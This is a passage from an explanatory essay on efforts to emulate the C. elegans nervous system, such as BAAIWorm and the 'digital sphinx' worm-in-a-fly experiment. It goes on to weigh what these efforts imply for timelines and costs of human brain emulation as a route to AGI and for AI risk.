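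*Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans* (2024), published by the developers' own institute, the National Biomedical Imaging Center, describes where the model's parameters came from. The 302 neurons, each divided into compartments, the connections between them, and the body with 96 muscles are based on anatomical data. The developers also matched the neurons to electrical properties measured in experiments. They adjusted the connection weights and synaptic delays, which they had not measured, until the model's activity resembled activity observed in real worms.

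That is a better target than the Hiroshima researchers had, because it constrains what the neurons do as well as how the body moves. But the weights are still fitted, and many different sets of them might meet the target. Padraig Gleeson, who has long worked on OpenWorm, called BAAIWorm "an impressive body of work". BAAIWorm has simplified senses and simulates a generic worm.

*Frontier Approaches to Whole Brain Emulation (WBE)* (2025), a post on a personal blog, describes a team's attempt to reproduce BAAIWorm in the summer of 2025. The team spent weeks getting the software to run, then had trouble with the model's main behaviour. The worm's distance from the food consistently diverged from what they expected. They looked for the fault in the part that calculates the food gradient and discussed their results with one of the model's developers. The post does not establish whether the problem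 lay in BAAIWorm or in their copy of it, so it is only a reason for caution.

### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

Even if the simulated worm had reached the food every time, it would still be unclear how much we could learn about its neurons from that. *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a deliberately absurd experiment that connected a simulation of the worm's nervous system to a simulated fruit fly and got the fly to walk.

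The researchers connected the 148 sensors on the fly's body at random to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, so a worm neuron for smell might receive the angle of a fly's knee. The signals then spread through the worm's network, which the researchers left untrained. They set the weights of its connections from synapse counts and the signs from each neuron's transmitter. They added an artificial neural network to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's six legs, and trained it by reinforcement learning to match the recorded movements of real flies.

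The result walked very much like a fly, with realistic joint angles and coordination between the legs. Brunton and colleagues call it scientifically meaningless. A worm has no legs, and a fly has more motor neurons for its legs alone than a worm has neurons. All the learning took place in the added network, and they think a randomly connected network could have worked as well as the worm's wiring.

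They did not try that, however, and in the reviews published with *The digital sphinx*, one reviewer asked them to swap in a random network or shuffle the worm's connections and see if the fly still walked. Two others pointed out that a crawling worm also moves rhythmically, so its wiring might be supplying a useful rhythm. In that case the model would not be entirely meaningless, and a task such as visual navigation might prove much harder. The editors of the eLife version, published on 17 August 2026, rated the evidence for the paper's basic claim as "solid" but asked for more analysis.

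The missing control weakens the claim that the worm's wiring contributed nothing specific. It hardly affects the main point, because even if the wiring did provide a rhythm, the result would not be an emulation of a worm or a fly. Zanichelli and colleagues require an emulation to produce the right outputs through the same internal causes as the original, at whatever level of detail the modeller has chosen, and walking well is evidence only about the outputs.

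One reviewer also asked how the researchers could have discovered that their model was useless if they hadn't designed it to be useless. Anyone who connects a simulated worm brain to a simulated worm body through a trained network would face the same question. A more demanding test is to change something inside the model, for instance by silencing one neuron, and check whether the same intervention affects a real worm in the same way.

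### Two plans to measure the whole worm

Michael Skuhersky was a doctoral student in Boyden's laboratory when Dalrymple named him in 2021 as someone working in Nemaload's direction. In a 2025 essay for Asterisk, he blames the earlier failures mainly on timing. For decades, experimenters measured a neuron's electrical properties by attaching an electrode to it by hand, and could manage about three neurons at once. Microscopes that sweep a sheet of light through living tissue, and brighter calcium sensors, became good enough only after 2013, by which time the projects of 2011 had already stalled.

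Skuhersky proposes recording the whole nervous systems of thousands of worms during many kinds of behaviour. He would then use symbolic regression, a machine learning method that searches for formulas that fit data, to recover the strength of every connection and the electrical properties of every neuron. He concedes that extrasynaptic signals and the shapes of neurons may complicate this.

The harder problem is that recordings alone may not be enough. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that passive recordings often can't determine a model's parameters uniquely, which is the reason Dalrymple gave in 2011 for stimulating neurons. Data from thousands of worms would help show how much individuals differ, but fitting a single set of formulas to all of them could lead to the problem slugbait93 raised.

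In October 2025, Boyden and Konrad Körding, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, published *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, a plan that deals with both difficulties. They argue that the existing data sets are too small for a model of the whole worm, and hard to combine because the wiring, molecular and activity data come from different animals. They want to collect all three from the same worm, then repeat this with many more.

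An experimenter would first stimulate single neurons and groups of neurons in the living animal while recording the rest, much as Leifer's group did. The experimenter would then preserve the worm and map its connections and molecules with expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue so that a light microscope can resolve finer detail. The live measurements would provide a first working model, built from the measured relations between input and output. Comparing those measurements with the molecular map might show how to predict what a neuron does from what it contains.

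A reader commenting on the essay asked why this approach should succeed where OpenWorm had not, or whether the two were the same. Boyden and Körding start with the measurements that OpenWorm had hoped others would supply. They would also test the model by altering it, for example by removing an ion channel from the simulation and comparing the result with a worm that lacks the same channel.

They do not propose Kaufman's test of copying a learned behaviour, and neither Leifer's atlas, BAAIWorm nor the digital sphinx included it. But the test would require measuring and then scanning the same individual, and part of the preparation has been done. Atanas and colleagues checked that their strain still learns normally, so experimenters could train such worms before recording them. However, that strain's neurons can't be activated with light, and Leifer's strain, whose neurons can be, barely crawls.

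## 2011 to 2026: what the worm says about brain emulation as a route to AGI

Kaufman looked into the worm because he wanted to know about emulating human brains. *Whole Brain Emulation* (2011) begins with Robin Hanson's view that emulation was the most likely route to artificial intelligence. This route is attractive because it seems to need no theory of how intelligence works. If researchers can copy what each neuron does and how the neurons connect, the copy should think because the original did. A working human emulation would be artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. So if nobody could copy the worm's 302 neurons, AGI by this route looked distant.

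niconiconi repeated Kaufman's estimate that human emulation was "probably hundreds of years" away, but made no argument about AGI. Others drew that inference.

### Kaufman's arithmetic

Kaufman explained the estimate in a comment under his LessWrong post and revised it in *Whole Brain Emulation and Nematodes*. In the revised version, people had been trying to simulate the worm for at least 15 years and would probably succeed in about ten more. He guessed that the worm needed about a hundredth as much discovery and innovation as a human, and that early successes would attract enough people to speed up the work tenfold. That gives:

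- 100 × (15 + 10) = 2,500 years at the worm's pace
- 2,500 ÷ 10 = 250 years with the extra effort

In an earlier comment, he counted from the connectome's publication in 1986, so he used 25 + 10 years and got about 350 years.

Only the first input, the 25 years, has anything to do with the worm's record. The other two are guesses, and changing either by a factor of ten changes the answer by a factor of ten:

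| Discovery needed for a human, relative to the worm | No speed-up | Tenfold speed-up | Hundredfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 250 years | 25 years | 2.5 years |
| 100 times | 2,500 years | 250 years | 25 years |
| 1,000 times | 25,000 years | 2,500 years | 250 years |

The delay in emulating the worm matters much less. Kaufman's ten years ended in 2021, and there was still no emulation in 2026, so the 25 years should now be at least 30. That raises his answer from 250 years to at least 300.

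Readers challenged the factor of 100. One cited the Human Genome Project, where most of the work went into developing methods and the rest then went quickly. Kaufman replied that he was already talking about methods. He thought that what worked in a worm would mostly not work in a person, because worms are transparent and thin, have few inputs and outputs, and don't learn much. He agreed that this was not strong evidence.

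Another reader suspected that most of the difficulty lay in understanding individual cells, however many there are. In that case, a worm emulation would arrive only shortly before emulations of larger brains, and the factor would be far smaller than 100. A third said it would be more worrying if somebody had emulated the worm ten years earlier and then got nowhere with a snail. On this view, the stall might come from one missing method, and nobody can tell how hard the next animal would be until the worm has been emulated.

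Kaufman's conclusion on his blog was more tentative than the arithmetic. He wrote that there were "huge uncertainties" but that he didn't expect anybody to upload a human this century.

### Rockets and a Mars colony

In 2021, a commenter on niconiconi's post objected that an underfunded project's failure is little evidence of how hard its goal is. The commenter gave the example of landing rockets upright, which a poorly funded group could easily have failed to do even if the task was not centuries away. Kaufman replied that emulating a worm is to emulating a human as landing a rocket is to founding a colony on Mars.

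The commenter had a good point in questioning the 25 years. Dalrymple had stopped without raising most of his budget, and Kaufman's formula counts a year when hardly anyone worked on the problem the same as a year of full effort. Kaufman's reply defended a different part of the calculation, the factor of 100, which better funding for the worm would not change.

The same commenter estimated that computing power had never been the obstacle. Max Schons, who led the project behind the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, supports this in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), noting that a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons.

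For a human brain, computing power did look like an obstacle in 2011. Kaufman calculated that a detailed emulation would need computers a million times faster than the best then available, which would take about thirty years of steady doubling. The gap has since narrowed. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion very simple neurons, as many as a human brain has, on about 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120th of real speed. But they faced the worm modellers' problem at a much larger scale, because they had to guess most of the wiring from an MRI scan, which is far too coarse to show single cells.

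### Whether slow progress is a bad thing

Several commenters on niconiconi's post, including Josh Jacobson, RomanS, Moros and Dalrymple, discussed whether anyone should regret the slow progress. The usual argument for wanting emulation early is that an emulated human might be a safer first AGI than a machine with unfamiliar goals, because people know roughly what a human mind is like. Many emulated copies of trusted people could also help make other AI systems safe.

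*Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, which Steven Byrnes published in April 2023, treats emulation before AGI as desirable but unrealistic. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, a danger to humanity's survival or long-term future.) His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A connectome leaves out a lot that may matter, including changes in gene activity, extrasynaptic signals and the brain's non-neuronal cells.
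2. Nobody can measure and simulate all of this down to the subcellular level, so researchers have to work out which details they can leave out.
3. They can't do that without understanding what each part of the brain does.
4. Once they understand the brain's learning methods that well, somebody can build an AGI that uses those methods without copying any particular person, and probably will.

Learned food aversions show why the third step is hard to avoid. An animal that gets nauseous several hours after eating something new may refuse that food afterwards. A researcher who recorded the relevant neurons for a few seconds at a time would miss the slow chemical process that connects the meal to the nausea, and would have no reason to look for it unless they already knew what those neurons were for.

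The worm provides decent evidence for the first three steps. Biologists had mapped its wiring decades before the Princeton group found neurons that apparently communicate only by means other than that wiring. The worm can't be used to test the fourth step, because a worm's learning methods would not produce an AGI.

Byrnes also doesn't treat the worm as decisive. When a reader said that niconiconi's post made all this seem very difficult, Byrnes replied that a human emulation might be easier than a worm's in some ways. One reason could be that a worm has so few neurons that each may have to do several jobs. A modeller may also need to include the rest of the body, since, as one of Kaufman's readers had pointed out, the nervous system is only a small part of how a worm works. Schons adds that a crawling worm is unusually hard to record because its head swings by nearly twice its own width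 every second.

Some critics of emulation research extend the fourth step and conclude that the research does harm unless it succeeds completely. A programme that solved most of the problem would produce no emulation, but AI developers could use its findings. Modellers might also train a neural network to fill in whatever they had not measured, as the worm modellers did with their weights. In a human emulation, this could produce a capable system whose values were no longer reliably human, which would remove the main reason for wanting an emulation first.

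Byrnes still supports mapping brains (connectomics), but he is pessimistic about using the maps to produce emulations. He believes that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, runs a fairly uniform learning method, while older regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of specialised circuits behind drives such as hunger and sociability. On this view, a map of the cortex would mostly record what one brain had learned and reveal little about how it learned. A map of the older regions could help researchers understand where human motives come from, which he would like them to do before anyone builds brain-like AGI. His argument depends heavily on his theory of the brain, which he presents as his own opinion, not a consensus.

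*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 LessWrong memo, gives a reason to think that both the hopes and the fears about emulation are too large. It estimates that spending $100 million on emulation before AGI would bring AGI forward by only about a day, and would shorten the wait for emulation after AGI by only about 0.3 months. The one-day figure comes from an appendix that the AI model Claude mostly wrote, so it is accurate to within an order of magnitude at best.

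### Flies, mice and people

Zanichelli and colleagues find that nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with single-cell resolution. The best recordings cover about half of the worm's neurons and about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain. Mapping has gone better, with the cost per neuron falling from about $16,500 in today's money for the original worm connectome to around $100 for recent projects on larval zebrafish.

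Mapping a human brain is still far too expensive. According to Schons, checking the computer's tracing of a single mouse neuron costs about $1,000. To map a whole brain for $1 billion, the total cost per neuron would have to fall to about $10 for a mouse and one cent for a human.

Fruit fly emulation is now ahead of worm emulation in some respects. In 2024, researchers at Berkeley ran a model of the fly's entire brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, based on its connectome. They fed a simulated sugar signal into the taste neurons and let the activity spread, calculating each neuron's firing rate from its inputs and the strength and sign of each connection. The activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, and the model reproduced feeding and grooming responses. The worm's connectome did worse when the Princeton group tested it, so the worm may be an unusually difficult case.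 However, most of the model fly brain was silent during the feeding test, and the model couldn't fly, court or learn.

In March 2026 Eon Systems, which aims to map connectomes and turn them into emulations, demonstrated a simulated fruit fly. A reply on LessWrong objected that nobody had uploaded a fly yet. By Kaufman's test, an upload would have to reproduce something one particular fly had learned. Lifelike movement would not be enough, as the digital sphinx showed. Byrnes had already said he was hopeful about Eon's mapping but expected trouble with the emulation.

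Schons gives what he calls optimistic estimates for the remaining steps to human brain emulation. With about $100 million, researchers could produce an accurate emulation of a fly or a larval fish within three to eight years. If that worked, a mouse might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He says the costs could easily be ten times higher and the human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer. The estimate of tens of billions for a human also looks optimistic, since his own extrapolation from current prices puts the first human connectome alone at about $100 billion.

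A human emulation would therefore cost some hundreds of times as much as a fly's, which isn't far from Kaufman's factor of 100. But Kaufman multiplied years, and a well-funded project can buy more microscopes and run them in parallel, so a hundred times the work need not take a hundred times as long.

Schons's dates are still compatible with Kaufman's softer conclusion. Kaufman was talking about uploading a person, whereas Schons expects the first human emulation to be generic, built from many people's data and without anyone's memories. A 50-year delay would push even that to the end of the century.

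Apart from Kaufman's arithmetic, the worm matters to this plan because it can test the plan's method. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a mammal's brain will remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future, because the brain has to be alive, whereas dead tissue can be imaged for as long as necessary. They therefore want researchers to learn from small animals how a neuron's structure and molecules determine what it does, then apply those rules to maps of larger brains. Nobody has worked out such rules yet, even for the worm. If researchers can't find them in an animal where they can measure nearly everything, they will have trouble justifying a human emulation built on such rules.

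### Machine learning and the order of arrival

In 2011 one of Kaufman's readers asked whether he couldn't say the same about AGI projects, which had also failed for years. The question was fair, but what has happened since shows the risk of extrapolating from repeated failures. *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (Digg, November 2026) reports the provisional estimate of a DeepMind co-founder, who defines "Minimal AGI" as the least capable system he would count as AGI. Legg works in the industry, and Dalrymple's forecasts show that insiders can be wrong. But even if Legg's date slipped by fifteen years, it would still come before Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation.

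One reason for the difference is the data each field needs. Developers trained language models on text that people had already written, and they can test a change to a model by running it. An emulation needs measurements from living animals, and then from their preserved tissue, that nobody has made.

Even if emulations arrived in time, they would have trouble competing on cost. The memo estimates that one human emulation running at normal speed would need about 20,000 high-end AI chips, mostly to hold the state of its synapses in memory. Renting those chips at current prices would cost $40,000 an hour, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. An emulation might run up to five times faster than a person, but not hundreds of times faster. These estimates assume a fairly detailed model of each neuron, and a simpler model that worked would be cheaper. Still, other AI would do most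 work for so much less that the only reason to use an emulation would be wanting a particular person or a human mind.

AI could also speed up emulation, and it has already begun to speed up mapping. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million, and that paying people to correct the computer's tracing would cost another $7–21 billion. Schons reports that PATHFINDER, an AI tool from Google, cuts that human work about eightyfold. If the cost fell in proportion, the corrections would cost roughly $90–260 million. Jain and Lichtman (2026) argue that AI will drive much of the progress in brain mapping and make sophisticated simulations of neural circuits possible.

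Biologists had largely finished mapping the worm's nervous system by 1986, so faster mapping mainly brings other animals to the point where the worm got stuck. AI may also help with the step after mapping. Zanichelli and colleagues describe work by Simeon and colleagues, who trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict neural activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. But the networks had no senses or body, and they learned patterns of activity without having to reproduce their causes. Even with better networks, researchers would still need experiments that stimulate neurons.

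Schons doubts that AI will speed up the whole process, because many of the steps have to happen in order and involve handling tissue, where chemistry limits the speed. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* considers the more extreme case where superintelligent AI already exists and does all the thinking. Researchers would still have to find out how neurons change as they learn, test the method on at least one whole mouse brain, and then prepare and scan a human one. The memo estimates that this would take at least about six months if everything worked the first time, and more realistically over a year. On that estimate, AI could greatly shorten Kaufman's timeline of centuries, but the AGI that Hanson expected from emulation would have to exist first.
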